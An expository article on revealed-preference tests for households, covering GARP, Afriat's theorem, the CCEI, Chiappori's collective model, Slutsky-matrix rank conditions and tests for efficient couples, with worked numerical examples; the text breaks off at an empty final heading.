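# Collective household models and revealed-preference tests for choices made by several decision makers

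## Budgets, choices and the test for a single decision maker

A collective household model treats a couple or family as several people, each with their own preferences, who decide together what to buy and choose efficiently, so that no member could be made better off without making another worse off. The economist Pierre-André Chiappori proposed it in 1988 as an alternative to the older practice of treating a whole household as one consumer. It is hard to tell which description is right, because surveys record what a household bought and what it paid, but hardly ever who argued for what. *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) used survey data to test whether a household's choices could have come from one decision maker or from several who reached efficient agreements. Its tests need only prices and quantities, and they build on an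 older test for a single decision maker, which Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian developed between the 1960s and the 1980s.

### What a purchase reveals

Each observation t in the data consists of a vector pₜ, which lists the price of every good, and a bundle xₜ, which lists the quantities the household bought at those prices. The amount spent, pₜ·xₜ, is the sum of each price times its quantity, and the analyst treats it as the budget. The household could also have afforded any other bundle y with pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ, but did not choose it.

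A utility function U gives every bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles the chooser likes better. It rationalises the data if, at every observation, the chosen bundle has at least as high a number as every other bundle the budget allowed. The unitary model is the hypothesis that a single fixed U rationalises all the group's choices.

Stated that way, the hypothesis cannot be tested, because a constant utility function, which represents a chooser who is indifferent between everything, rationalises any data (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Economists therefore add a mild requirement, local non-satiation, which says that close to any bundle there is always another that the chooser prefers. If y cost no more than xₜ, then xₜ must be at least as good as y. If y cost strictly less, xₜ must be strictly better, since otherwise the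 chooser could have bought a bundle near y that was better than xₜ and still within the budget.

Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. If a household buys bundle xₜ at prices pₜ when another bundle y would have cost no more, it directly reveals a preference for xₜ over y, written xₜ R y. If y would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, written xₜ P y. If x₁ R x₂ and x₂ R x₃, the household indirectly reveals a preference for x₁ over x₃, even if it never had the chance to choose between those two.

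The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids a chain of such comparisons from closing into a loop that contains a strict one. In symbols, if a chain leads from xₜ to xₛ, then pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ, which means that the better bundle xₜ must not have been cheaper when the household bought xₛ. Samuelson's axiom covered only pairs of bundles, and Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains in 1950. Both assumed that the economist could see a consumer's entire demand function. In 1967, Afriat worked instead from a finite list of purchases, which is what real data look like. He called his condition cyclical consistency, and Varian renamed it GARP in 1982.

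### Afriat's theorem

That a utility maximiser satisfies GARP is nearly obvious. Utility can't fall as one goes round a loop of preferences and end up below where it started. The surprise is the converse. By Afriat's theorem, whenever a finite data set satisfies GARP there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that rationalises it. (Concave means, roughly, that mixtures are at least as good as the average of what goes into them.) Both conditions are in turn equivalent to a third: one can find a number Uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each observation such that, for every pair s and t,

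Uₛ − Uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

These are Afriat's inequalities. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain where they come from in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Uₜ can be read as the utility of the bundle bought at t, and λₜ as the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought at t. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the gain in utility from moving from xₜ to xₛ is at most the slope at xₜ times the distance. If the consumer has spent the budget optimally, the slope in each good is λₜ times the good's price. Substituting these slopes into the bound gives the inequality.

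The inequalities also supply the utility function. Take

U(x) = the smallest, over all t, of Uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Each observation defines a plane, and the value of U at any point is the height of the lowest plane there. If y was affordable at t, the plane for t has height at most Uₜ at y, so U(y) ≤ Uₜ. The inequalities guarantee that U(xₜ) = Uₜ, so no affordable bundle has higher utility than the chosen bundle xₜ.

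Assuming concavity therefore adds no testable restriction here. If some non-satiated utility function can explain a set of purchases, a concave and increasing one can too. Philip Reny showed in 2015 that GARP remains sufficient with infinitely many observations, and *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) extends this to budgets with curved boundaries, provided the unaffordable bundles form a convex set.

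The theorem also lets economists test the theory without choosing a formula for utility. The usual alternative is to choose one, estimate its parameters and check whether the fitted equations obey the theory's restrictions. A rejection is then ambiguous, because the household may not be maximising anything or the economist may have picked the wrong formula. Cherchye and colleagues make this complaint about earlier parametric tests of household models. A GARP violation avoids this ambiguity because it rules out every non-satiated utility function. A pass shows only that some utility function fits, and usually many others fit too.

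The test still assumes that tastes don't change over the period, that prices and quantities are measured correctly, and that goods are divisible. Dziewulski and colleagues show why divisibility matters with a consumer who can buy only whole units, and who buys one unit of good 1 at prices (3, 2) and one unit of good 2 at prices (2, 3). Each time the other good was cheaper, so GARP fails. But both purchases are optimal for a consumer who cares only about the number of units, with utility x₁ + x₂, because the money saved by choosing the cheaper good wouldn't buy a second unit. This problem goes away if the consumer can spend the leftover money on a divisible good, even one the analyst doesn't observe.

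### Running the test

Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma set out the standard procedure in *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*. For n observations, direct preferences are recorded in an n-by-n table, with a 1 in row i, column j if the household could afford xⱼ when it bought xᵢ, and a 0 otherwise. Warshall's algorithm then adds all the indirect preferences. It takes each observation k in turn and, wherever there is a 1 from i to k and a 1 from k to j, enters a 1 from i to j. The data violate GARP if, for some pair with a 1 from i to j in the completed table, xᵢ was strictly cheaper than xⱼ at the prices pⱼ.

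The middle step earns its keep once there are three goods. Suppose a household buys a single unit of one good on each of three days:

| | Price of good A | Price of good B | Price of good C | Bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | one A |
| Day 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | one B |
| Day 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | one C |

On day 1 the household chose A when it could have afforded B. It chose B over C on day 2, and C over A on day 3. No two days contradict each other, because on day 1, for instance, the household could not afford C. Warshall's algorithm finds the contradiction by using day 2 to link A to C. This ranks A above C, yet on day 3 the household paid 2 for C when A cost 1. With only two goods, any contradiction shows up between some pair of days, so checking pairs is enough.

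Testing GARP takes little computation. Warshall's algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of n, so doubling the number of observations multiplies the work by eight. Talla Nobibon and colleagues reduced this to the square of n by sorting observations into groups whose members all connect to one another through chains. GARP fails exactly when some comparison inside a group is strict.

### A violation in numbers

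A violation needs at least two goods and two days. This example is from Echenique (2021), *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, with prices and quantities scaled up to whole numbers. On day 1, a loaf of bread costs 1 and a packet of coffee costs 2, and the household buys 4 loaves and 8 packets. On day 2, bread costs 2 and coffee costs 1, and the household buys 10 loaves and no coffee.

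| | Cost of the day-1 bundle | Cost of the day-2 bundle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At day-1 prices | 20 | 10 |
| At day-2 prices | 16 | 20 |

On day 1 the household spent 20 when the day-2 bundle would have cost 10, so it strictly prefers the day-1 bundle. On day 2 it spent 20 when the day-1 bundle would have cost 16, so it strictly prefers the day-2 bundle. No utility function can rank each bundle strictly above the other. Afriat's inequalities cannot hold either. They require U₂ − U₁ ≤ −10λ₁ and U₁ − U₂ ≤ −4λ₂, and adding the two gives 0 ≤ −10λ₁ − 4λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

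GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and real purchases can fail it by pennies. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI, measures how serious a violation is. For a given number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence of a preference only if the rejected bundle cost no more than e times what the household spent. Lowering e first discards the comparisons in which the two bundles cost nearly the same. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which GARP holds. In the example, the day-1 comparison is discarded once e drops below 10/20 = 0.5, and the day-2 comparison once it drops below 16/20 = 0.8. Discarding either comparison removes the violation, so the CCEI is 0.8. With more observations, a computer can approximate the index by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it and rerunning the GARP check. *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, by Cherchye,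 De Rock and colleagues, also gives an algorithm that finds the CCEI exactly in polynomial time, and proves that a finer index of Varian's, with a separate e for each observation, is NP-hard to compute.

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, analysed the purchases of 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, and the results illustrate typical values of the index. The patients earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and admission to dances, while experimenters doubled or halved the prices of groups of goods over seven weeks. Nine of the 38 violated GARP. Eight of those nine had an index between 0.91 and 0.99, and the ninth had 0.81. Varian suggested a cut-off of 0.95, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", and four of the nine fall below it.

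Applied papers often interpret a CCEI of 0.8 as a consumer wasting 20 percent of their income. Echenique thinks this is wrong, and the example supports him. If waste means paying too much for the same goods, the household could have bought each day's bundle at the other day's prices for 16 + 10 = 26 instead of 40, a saving of 35 percent. Polisson and Quah (2024) defend a more careful reading in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. For any margin slightly above 20 percent, there is a utility function under which the household never overpaid by more than that margin for the utility it reached that day. But under every well-behaved utility function, it could have saved very nearly 20 percent on at least one day.

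Echenique's second objection applies directly to the problem of several decision makers. He imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, who each have the same two "selves" with different tastes. Alice's usual self does the shopping in nine periods out of ten, while Bob's two selves take turns. Both get a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst loop in the data and so can't measure how often the other self did the shopping.

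The CCEI can also equal 1 when the choices violate GARP. Suppose the household had spent 25 on day 2, on 10 loaves and 5 packets. At day-1 prices that bundle costs exactly 20, the amount spent on day 1, so GARP still fails. But the slightest reduction in e removes the day-1 comparison, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews (2026) proves in *Revealed Rationality* that such ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous distribution. Someone working with shop prices should check GARP as well as compute the index.

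### Two people behind the same purchases

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no affordable alternative makes one member better off without making another worse off. Suppose the bread and coffee belong to Ann, who cares only for coffee, and Ben, who cares only for bread. On day 1 they have 20 to spend and buy 4 loaves for Ben and 8 packets for Ann. This is efficient, since buying another loaf for Ben would leave Ann with half a packet less. If Ann kept one of the loaves, the outcome would be inefficient, because giving it to Ben would make him better off without making her worse off. An efficient outcome need not be fair, and spending all 20 on bread for Ben would also be efficient.

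On day 2, the household buys 10 loaves and Ben gets all of them. Giving Ann any coffee would leave him with less bread. So both days are efficient, and neither person's tastes have changed. The purchases still violate GARP because Ann had 16 of the 20 to spend on day 1 and nothing on day 2. Real couples' purchases often violate GARP too.

If the split instead stays fixed, with Ann having 16 and Ben 4 on both days, they buy 16 packets and 2 loaves on day 2. That bundle would have cost 34 on day 1, when the budget was 20, so the loop disappears and GARP holds. Afriat's construction, with U₁ = 0, U₂ = 4 and both λs equal to 1, gives the imaginary single consumer a utility from b loaves and c packets equal to the smaller of b + 2c − 20 and 2b + c − 16. A real single person who always spends a fifth of the budget on bread would buy the same things. Cherchye and colleagues note that, more generally,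 if bargaining power stays constant across all the observations, the collective and unitary models place the same restrictions on what a household can buy.

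## Chiappori's model of a household with several decision makers

Ann and Ben's purchases violated GARP because most of the money went to Ann on one day and all of it to Ben on the other. Around 1980 Manser and Brown, and separately McElroy and Horney, tried to explain such shifts using bargaining models from cooperative game theory. Such a model specifies what each spouse would be left with if they failed to agree, and a rule for dividing the gains from agreement. Together these determine a single outcome. If the data contradict the model, the couple may still be bargaining, but by a different rule.

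In *Rational Household Labor Supply*, Chiappori (1988) assumed that the two household members have their own preferences and reach an efficient outcome, but he left open how they reach it. They might bargain, follow custom or defer to whoever earns more. Bargaining models with an efficient solution, such as Nash's, are special cases of his model.

Chiappori first applied this to hours of work. In his setting the economist sees the household's total consumption and each member's working hours, but not how the members divide the consumption. If each member cares only about their own leisure and consumption, some patterns of hours contradict the model. Chiappori derived the conditions for consistency with the model, both for estimated labour supply functions and for a finite list of choices. Leisure is convenient to study because the economist knows whose it is, which is usually not the case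 with groceries.

### A weighted sum of two utilities

If both members' utility functions are concave, an efficient household acts as if it maximised

U₁ + μU₂

over everything its budget allows, for some positive number μ. (The exceptions are borderline cases in which one member counts for nothing.) The number μ is the Pareto weight of member 2, with member 1's weight set to 1. To see where it comes from, plot every pair of utilities the household could reach with its budget, with member 1's utility on the horizontal axis and member 2's on the vertical. The efficient outcomes lie along the upper right edge, the Pareto frontier. Concavity makes this edge bulge outwards, so at each point on it one can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives μ. A higher μ moves the household along the edge towards outcomes that member 2 prefers.

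In *Sharing Rule Identification for General Collective Consumption Models*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2012) write the problem in a very general form. Part of each good may go to member 1, part to member 2 and part to both at once, and each member may care about what the other consumes. The weight μ may change with prices, the household's budget and outside circumstances such as who earns the income.

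Suppose, though, that μ never changes. For any bundle q, let W(q) be the highest value of U₁ + μU₂ that the two people can reach by dividing q between them. W gives each bundle a single number, so it is an ordinary utility function, and the household always buys the affordable bundle with the highest W. Its purchases therefore satisfy GARP, and no test on them could distinguish the household from a single consumer. When μ changes, W changes too, and the household looks like a single consumer whose tastes change.

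This blurs the border between the unitary and collective models. In *Collective and unitary models*, Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2004) consider a weight that depends on something like divorce law but not on prices or the budget. While the law stays the same, the household responds to prices exactly as a single consumer would. When the law changes, the household's purchases change, but an economist could always treat the law as one of the things that shape its tastes. Browning, Chiappori and Lechene would therefore class this case as unitary, although it is called collective in most applied work.

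A change in the weight can also leave the household's total purchases the same. This happens if Ann and Ben would each spend an extra unit of money on the same things, because the change only moves money from one to the other. Two people rarely match that exactly, but couples who chose each other for their similar tastes may come close.

### A shift in power that breaks GARP

Suppose Ann and Ben now like both goods. Ann's utility from b loaves of bread and c packets of coffee is log b + 3 log c, and Ben's is 3 log b + log c. Ann then spends a quarter of her money on bread and three quarters on coffee, whatever the prices, and Ben does the reverse. If the household has 20 to spend and maximises Ann's utility plus μ times Ben's, it spends 20/(1 + μ) on Ann and the rest on Ben.

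As in the earlier example, bread costs 1 and coffee 2 on day 1, and bread costs 2 and coffee 1 on day 2. Let μ be 1/9 on day 1 and 9 on day 2.

| | Spent on Ann | Spent on Ben | Ann consumes | Ben consumes | Household buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | 18 | 2 | 4.5 loaves, 6.75 packets | 1.5 loaves, 0.25 packets | 6 loaves, 7 packets |
| Day 2 | 2 | 18 | 0.25 loaves, 1.5 packets | 6.75 loaves, 4.5 packets | 7 loaves, 6 packets |

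The day-2 bundle would have cost 7 + 12 = 19 on day 1, and the day-1 bundle would have cost 12 + 7 = 19 on day 2. Both are less than the 20 the household spent each day, so its choices violate GARP.

Had μ stayed at 1, each day's bundle would have cost 25 on the other day, and GARP would hold.

The violation occurs only if the weights shift a lot and in a particular direction. With weights of 1/3 and 3, each bundle would cost 21.25 on the other day, and the household would pass. The household also passes if Ben has the high weight on day 1 and Ann on day 2, because it then buys mostly bread when bread is cheap and mostly coffee when coffee is cheap, as a thrifty single shopper might. Many couples whose balance of power shifts will therefore pass the test for a single decision maker.

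### Splitting the budget

On day 1 Ann consumed what she would have bought on her own with 18, and Ben consumed what he would have bought on his own with 2. Chiappori describes household decisions this way in *Collective Labour Supply and Welfare* (1992). The members first divide their non-labour income by a sharing rule, and then each chooses their own work and consumption.

When all goods are private and members care only about their own consumption, this two-step description is equivalent to efficiency. Suppose an efficient household spends ρ on Ann. If another bundle costing no more than ρ would make her happier, the household could buy it for her without changing Ben's, so the original choice wasn't efficient. Ann's bundle must therefore be the best for her that ρ can buy. By the same argument, Ben's bundle must be the best for him that the remaining money can buy.

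The converse also holds. Suppose the two split the budget and each buys the best bundle they can afford. Any bundle Ann likes better than the one she chose must cost more than her share, or she would have bought it. Any bundle Ben likes at least as well as his own must cost at least his share, or he could have bought it and used the money left over to get something better still. Making Ann better off without hurting Ben would therefore cost more than the household has.

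Few couples run their finances this way. An allowance or pocket money works like this on a small scale, but Browning, Chiappori and Lechene doubt that any household does it for all its private goods, which include much of the food eaten at home. The claim is only that an efficient household's choices look as if it had used a sharing rule.

The shares are also easier to interpret than μ. Multiplying Ben's utility function by ten doesn't change the tastes it describes, but μ must then fall to a tenth of its old value to produce the same purchases, while the amount spent on Ben stays the same. Cherchye and colleagues note that this is why economists often treat a member's share of the budget as a measure of bargaining power. But the share can vary with prices even when μ is constant, so a changing share doesn't by itself refute the unitary model.

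The description still holds if Ann's happiness also depends on how happy Ben is with his own consumption, because her concern adds to the weight on his utility. It fails if she cares which goods he consumes, for instance if she dislikes his smoking, because the market price of cigarettes does not reflect her discomfort.

### What price responses reveal

Instead of comparing purchases one by one, an economist can estimate the household's demand function, which gives the quantity of every good it would buy at any prices and budget. Let y be the budget. The compensated response of good i to the price of good j is

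sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂qᵢ/∂y.

Each entry in the Slutsky matrix S is the change in purchases of good i when the price of good j rises slightly and the household receives just enough extra money to afford its old bundle. For a single utility maximiser, S is symmetric, so a small compensated rise in the price of coffee affects bread purchases exactly as an equal compensated rise in the price of bread affects coffee purchases. S is also negative semidefinite, which means that after a compensated price change the consumer never buys more, on balance, of the goods that have become more expensive.

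In a household of two, a price change can also shift the balance of power. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, separate the two effects. With μ held fixed, the household acts like a single consumer, so its compensated responses form a matrix Σ that is symmetric and negative semidefinite. Letting μ move adds a second term:

sᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + (∂qᵢ/∂μ) vⱼ, where vⱼ = ∂μ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂μ/∂y.

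Here vⱼ is how much a compensated rise in the price of good j shifts the weight μ, and ∂qᵢ/∂μ is the effect of μ on purchases of good i. In matrix form, S = Σ + R. Column j of R lists the effects of μ on each good, multiplied by vⱼ, so R has rank at most one. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, proved that an efficient two-person household must have a Slutsky matrix of this form.

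The example of Ann and Ben shows why there is only one pattern. Each unit of money that moves from Ann to Ben shifts half a unit of spending from coffee to bread, whether a change in the price of bread or of coffee caused the move. With fifty goods, R has 2,500 entries, but there is still only one pattern because a couple can only move one way or the other along its Pareto frontier.

A third decision maker adds a second weight, so R can have rank two. The rank of R is at most one less than the number of members, so economists can use it to infer a minimum number of decision makers. If a couple with a child has price responses that fit rank two but not rank one, the child must have some say in what the family buys. A rank of one doesn't show that the child has no say, because two members' weights can affect purchases in the same way. Once there are as many members as goods, any matrix fits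 the condition.

Chiappori and Ekeland proved a converse in 2006. If a smooth demand function has this structure, uses up the budget and doesn't change when all prices and the budget rise in proportion, then some efficient two-person household could, at least locally, have produced it. They also showed that there is always such a household with only private goods, and another with only public goods. We therefore can't tell from purchases alone which goods the members share.

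The economist estimates S but can't observe how it divides into Σ and R. Subtracting the transpose of S (S with its rows and columns swapped) from S cancels Σ, because Σ is symmetric. The remaining matrix, M = R − Rᵀ, has rank at most two.

Every household satisfies this restriction when there are fewer than five goods. Swapping the rows and columns of M reverses the sign of every entry, and a matrix with that property has an even rank. M also can't have full rank, because multiplying it by the vector of prices gives zero. With four or fewer goods, the rank is therefore an even number below four, so it is at most two. With five goods, the rank can be four, which would refute the model.

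Testing the other property of Σ, that it is negative semidefinite, requires fewer goods. Some combinations of compensated price changes leave μ unchanged, and the household must respond to these as a single consumer would. With two goods, the only such combination is a proportional rise in all prices, which has no effect. With three goods there is at least one more, so the restriction rules out some behaviour, though Browning, Chiappori and Weiss warn that the test may have little power in practice. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2005), in *The collective model of household consumption*, also need only three goods for their revealed-preference test.

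### The Canadian surveys

Browning and Chiappori tested these conditions on Canadian household expenditure surveys. For people living alone, they could not reject the symmetry that the unitary model requires, but for couples they rejected it. For couples, they also rejected income pooling, the hypothesis that a household's purchases depend on its total income but not on who receives it. They did not reject any of the collective model's restrictions for couples.

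The singles act as a control, because symmetry should have failed for them too if the demand equations had simply been a poor description of how people shop. But the results still depend on the chosen equations, a standard form called the almost ideal demand system, and equations that suit single people might not suit married ones. There is some reason for caution in *It's complicated* (Hubner, 2026), which tested whether people in couples have the same mix of preferences as people living alone and rejected this in Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. Data can also pass the collective conditions more easily than the unitary ones, because the unitary model is the case in which R is zero.

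*Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) lists three studies of working hours that found a similar pattern, rejecting Slutsky symmetry but not the collective conditions.

### Distribution factors and the proportionality test

Many surveys record purchases at a single time and place, where everyone faces the same prices, so economists cannot use them to study how purchases respond to prices. They look instead for distribution factors, which are variables that affect the balance of power but not the members' preferences or the household's budget. In the unitary model, such a variable has no effect on purchases. One example is income pooling, which implies that the wife's share of a given total income does not affect what the household buys.

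Economists have also found distribution factors outside the household. In *Marriage Market, Divorce Legislation and Household Labor Supply* (2002), Chiappori, Fortin and Lacroix used divorce law and the ratio of men to women in the marriage market. In American data, wives worked less and husbands more where these conditions favoured women. Esther Duflo studied a South African reform that extended pensions to much of the black population, and found that the effect on children's health depended on whether a man or a woman received the money.

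These findings count against the unitary model, but they don't show that couples decide efficiently. Bourguignon and colleagues provide a test of efficiency. Since a distribution factor z can affect purchases only by changing μ,

∂qᵢ/∂z = (∂qᵢ/∂μ)(∂μ/∂z).

If we divide the effect of one factor on good i by the effect of another, the term ∂qᵢ/∂μ cancels. Only that term depends on the good, so the ratio of the two effects must be the same for every good.

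Suppose that when more of a couple's income goes to the wife, with total spending unchanged, the couple spends 6 more on coffee, 2 more on wine and 8 less on bread. If a change in divorce law raises the couple's coffee spending by 3, it must also raise their wine spending by 1 and cut their bread spending by 4. If wine spending fell instead, no single weight could explain both sets of changes. The test needs at least three goods, because with two goods and a fixed budget, any increase in spending on one means an equal cut in the other, and the couple would always pass.

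The test can also be run by controlling for how much coffee the couple buys. If coffee purchases respond to μ, a second distribution factor should then not improve predictions of the couple's wine spending, because coffee spending already reflects everything the factors could show about μ. Bourguignon and colleagues expect this version to detect violations more often, because it requires only one equation at a time, and they consider it more robust than comparing coefficients across several equations.

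With a single distribution factor, there is no ratio to compare, so any pattern of purchases is compatible with efficiency unless the economist assumes more about preferences. With two or more factors and no price variation, efficiency requires only proportionality. Bourguignon and colleagues proved that whenever proportionality holds, one can construct, at least locally, two utility functions and a weight that explain the purchases.

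If a bargaining theory also predicts which member each factor helps, then a factor that helps the wife and one that helps the husband must change purchases in opposite directions. Browning and others tested this restriction on Canadian data in 1994, using the partners' incomes, and did not reject it.

Where prices do vary, researchers can combine distribution factors with price responses. A distribution factor changes demands in proportion to the effects ∂qᵢ/∂μ, and each column of R is proportional to those same effects. So if divorce law moves spending from bread to coffee and wine in certain proportions, the part of the price responses that comes from shifts in power must have the same proportions. In Browning and Chiappori's test of this restriction, replacing any column of M with the measured effects of a distribution factor should not raise the rank of M.

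All these tests depend on choosing the right variables. Browning, Chiappori and Lechene point out that one can argue equally well that most demographic variables affect tastes or that they affect power. A windfall paid to one spouse is a better candidate because it seems unlikely to change anyone's tastes. Earnings are riskier because people choose how much to work. If earning more gives a spouse more influence, both spouses have a reason to work longer than is good for them as a couple. The outcome is then inefficient, because both could gain by agreeing to work less while keeping the balance of power unchanged.

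Passing the proportionality test doesn't establish efficiency either. Chiappori and Naidoo show in *Engel Curves of Noncooperative Households* that when prices don't vary, the purchases of a couple who don't cooperate at all can also fit the collective model.

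## What prices and purchases must show if two people decide efficiently

The tests on price responses and distribution factors use estimated demand functions. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2010), in *Collective Household Consumption Behavior*, point out that the conditions these tests check usually describe behaviour only near a given price and budget, whereas GARP applies to a whole list of purchases. In 2007, Cherchye and colleagues published a counterpart of GARP for couples in *Econometrica*. They kept the general setting of Browning and Chiappori, in which the economist doesn't know which goods a couple shares, who consumes the rest, or how much each partner cares about what the other consumes.

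### Dividing quantities and prices

Suppose Ann and Ben buy the bundle xₜ on day t. Some of it goes to Ann alone, some to Ben alone, and they share the rest. The list Xₜ contains these three parts, which add up to xₜ. Each person's utility can depend on all three parts, so Ann may enjoy seeing Ben in a new coat. The only restriction is that more of any part never makes either person worse off.

This restriction rules out cases where a non-smoker suffers from a partner's cigarettes. Cherchye and colleagues think it is milder than it looks, because the non-smoker may value the smoker's pleasure more than they mind the smoke, and many smokers go outside.

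Efficiency also determines how the price of each good is divided between the two people. Suppose heating costs 10 a unit and warms them both, and that Ann would pay 6 a unit for slightly more of it and Ben would pay 4. If Ann would pay 7 instead, extra heating would be worth 11 a unit to the two of them together, and both could gain by buying more. If she would pay only 5, both could gain by buying less. In an efficient household, therefore, the two amounts add up to the market price. Economists call these amounts personalised prices, or Lindahl prices. If Ben doesn't care what Ann has for lunch, her personalised price for her own sandwich is the full price and his is zero. If he likes her new coat, his personalised price for it is above zero and hers is less than the full price.

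Write πₜ for Ann's personalised prices for the three parts of the bundle. Ben's are then pₜ − πₜ, and neither person's prices may be negative. An efficient couple with concave utility functions could have made the purchases exactly when there is some way of dividing the quantities and prices on each day so that

- the bundles Xₜ at Ann's prices πₜ satisfy GARP, and
- the same bundles Xₜ at Ben's prices pₜ − πₜ satisfy GARP.

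Afriat's theorem explains why this is enough. If Ann's data satisfy GARP, she has a utility function U and numbers Uₜ and λₜ such that, for any other three-part bundle Z,

U(Z) ≤ Uₜ + λₜ πₜ·(Z − Xₜ).

Ben likewise has a utility function V and numbers Vₜ and κₜ such that

V(Z) ≤ Vₜ + κₜ (pₜ − πₜ)·(Z − Xₜ).

Now give Ben the Pareto weight μₜ = λₜ/κₜ and add μₜ times his inequality to hers. The personalised prices combine into market prices, and the result is

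U(Z) + μₜV(Z) ≤ Uₜ + μₜVₜ + λₜ pₜ·(Z − Xₜ).

If Z costs no more than the couple spent, the last term is zero or negative, so nothing they could afford gives a higher weighted sum than what they chose. Conversely, if the couple decides efficiently, then at their choice the extra utility Ann gets from a little more of each part, plus μₜ times the extra utility Ben gets, is proportional to the market price. Each person's contribution to that sum gives their personalised price.

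Economists can't observe either division. A household survey records how much heating and bread the couple bought. A careful diary might record who ate the bread, but not what Ann would have paid for slightly more heating. Economists therefore have to ask whether at least one division would make the purchases consistent with efficient decisions, and there are infinitely many possible divisions.

The search is also hard mathematically. For a single consumer, prices and quantities are both known, so Afriat's inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers Uₜ and λₜ. For a couple, the inequalities are not linear, because the cost of one day's bundle at Ann's prices on another day is an unknown price times an unknown quantity. Cherchye and colleagues considered it infeasible in general to check such inequalities directly, and looked for conditions that involve only market prices and total purchases.

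### Six rules for a couple

They hypothesize about who prefers what. "Ann prefers xᵢ to xⱼ" means that she likes what the couple bought on day i, and how they divided it, at least as much as what they bought and how they divided it on day j. The economist can't observe these preferences but can ask which combinations of them are possible. In their 2009 study of Russian households, Cherchye and colleagues set out six rules. If an efficient couple made the purchases, at least one assignment of preferences to Ann and Ben must satisfy all six.

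1. If the couple could afford xⱼ when they bought xᵢ, at least one of them prefers xᵢ to xⱼ. If both had been better off with xⱼ, they would have bought it and divided it as they did on day j.
2. Preferences form chains. If Ann prefers xᵢ to xₖ and xₖ to xⱼ, she also prefers xᵢ to xⱼ, and the same goes for Ben.
3. If the couple could afford xⱼ when they bought xᵢ, and one of them prefers xⱼ to xᵢ, the other must prefer xᵢ to xⱼ. Otherwise they should have bought xⱼ.
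4. If the couple could afford xⱼ and xₖ together when they bought xᵢ, and one of them prefers xⱼ to xᵢ, the other must prefer xᵢ to xₖ. Otherwise they should have bought both bundles, so that one of them had what xⱼ offers and the other what xₖ offers.
5. If one of them prefers xⱼ to xᵢ and the other prefers xₖ to xᵢ, then xᵢ must have cost no more on day i than xⱼ and xₖ together. Otherwise they could have bought both bundles and had money left over.
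6. If both of them prefer the same bundle xⱼ to xᵢ, then xᵢ must have cost no more on day i than xⱼ.

Rules 1 to 4 limit which preferences the economist can assign, and rules 5 and 6 check the assignment against the prices. GARP works the same way, and the six rules reduce to GARP when there is only one decision maker.

The rules also follow from the personalised prices. If the day-j bundle would have cost both Ann and Ben more than the day-i bundle at their own day-i prices, then xⱼ would have cost more than xᵢ at market prices, because their two costs add up to the market cost. The couple couldn't then have afforded xⱼ on day i. So if xⱼ was affordable on day i, at least one of them could have afforded the day-j bundle at their own prices and chose the day-i bundle instead.

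When the couple buys two bundles at once, Ben gets everything he would have had from xₖ, plus whatever comes into the house with xⱼ. The model therefore needs the assumption that extra goods never make either person worse off. If xⱼ included cigarettes that Ann smoked indoors, Ben might be worse off with both bundles than with xₖ alone.

### A rejection with three purchases

Cherchye and colleagues give an example with three goods and three days in which no assignment of preferences works. The couple buys x₁ = (8, 2, 1), x₂ = (2, 1, 8) and x₃ = (1, 8, 2), and the bundles cost:

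| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At day-1 prices (5, 2, 1) | 45 | 20 | 23 |
| At day-2 prices (2, 1, 5) | 23 | 45 | 20 |
| At day-3 prices (1, 5, 2) | 20 | 23 | 45 |

Each day the couple spent 45 when the other two bundles together would have cost 43.

Ann and Ben each have a favourite among the three bundles, so at least one bundle is nobody's favourite. Suppose it is x₃, and that Ann's favourite is x₁ and Ben's is x₂. On day 3 they could have bought both x₁ and x₂ for 43. Both would have been at least as well off as with x₃, and they would have had 2 left to spend on something else. If they had the same favourite, they could have bought it for 23 or less. The same argument applies whichever bundle is nobody's favourite, so an efficient couple could not have made these purchases, however they divided them.

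The couple in this example spends most of its money, 40 out of 45 each day, on whichever good is most expensive. Two people have to behave rather strangely to fail the test. They can break the six rules only if, on at least one day, they spent at least as much as two of their other bundles would have cost together that day. If that never happens, suppose that Ann always prefers the later of two bundles and Ben always prefers the earlier. Then one of them always prefers what they bought to any other bundle they could have afforded that day. They never both prefer the same alternative, and the rules about buying two bundles together never apply.

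Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues study a simpler test that ignores chains of preferences in *The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference for Collective Households*. With three purchases, a couple fails that test only if each bundle cost at least as much as the other two together. A couple can fail in other ways when there are four purchases.

### Why chains matter

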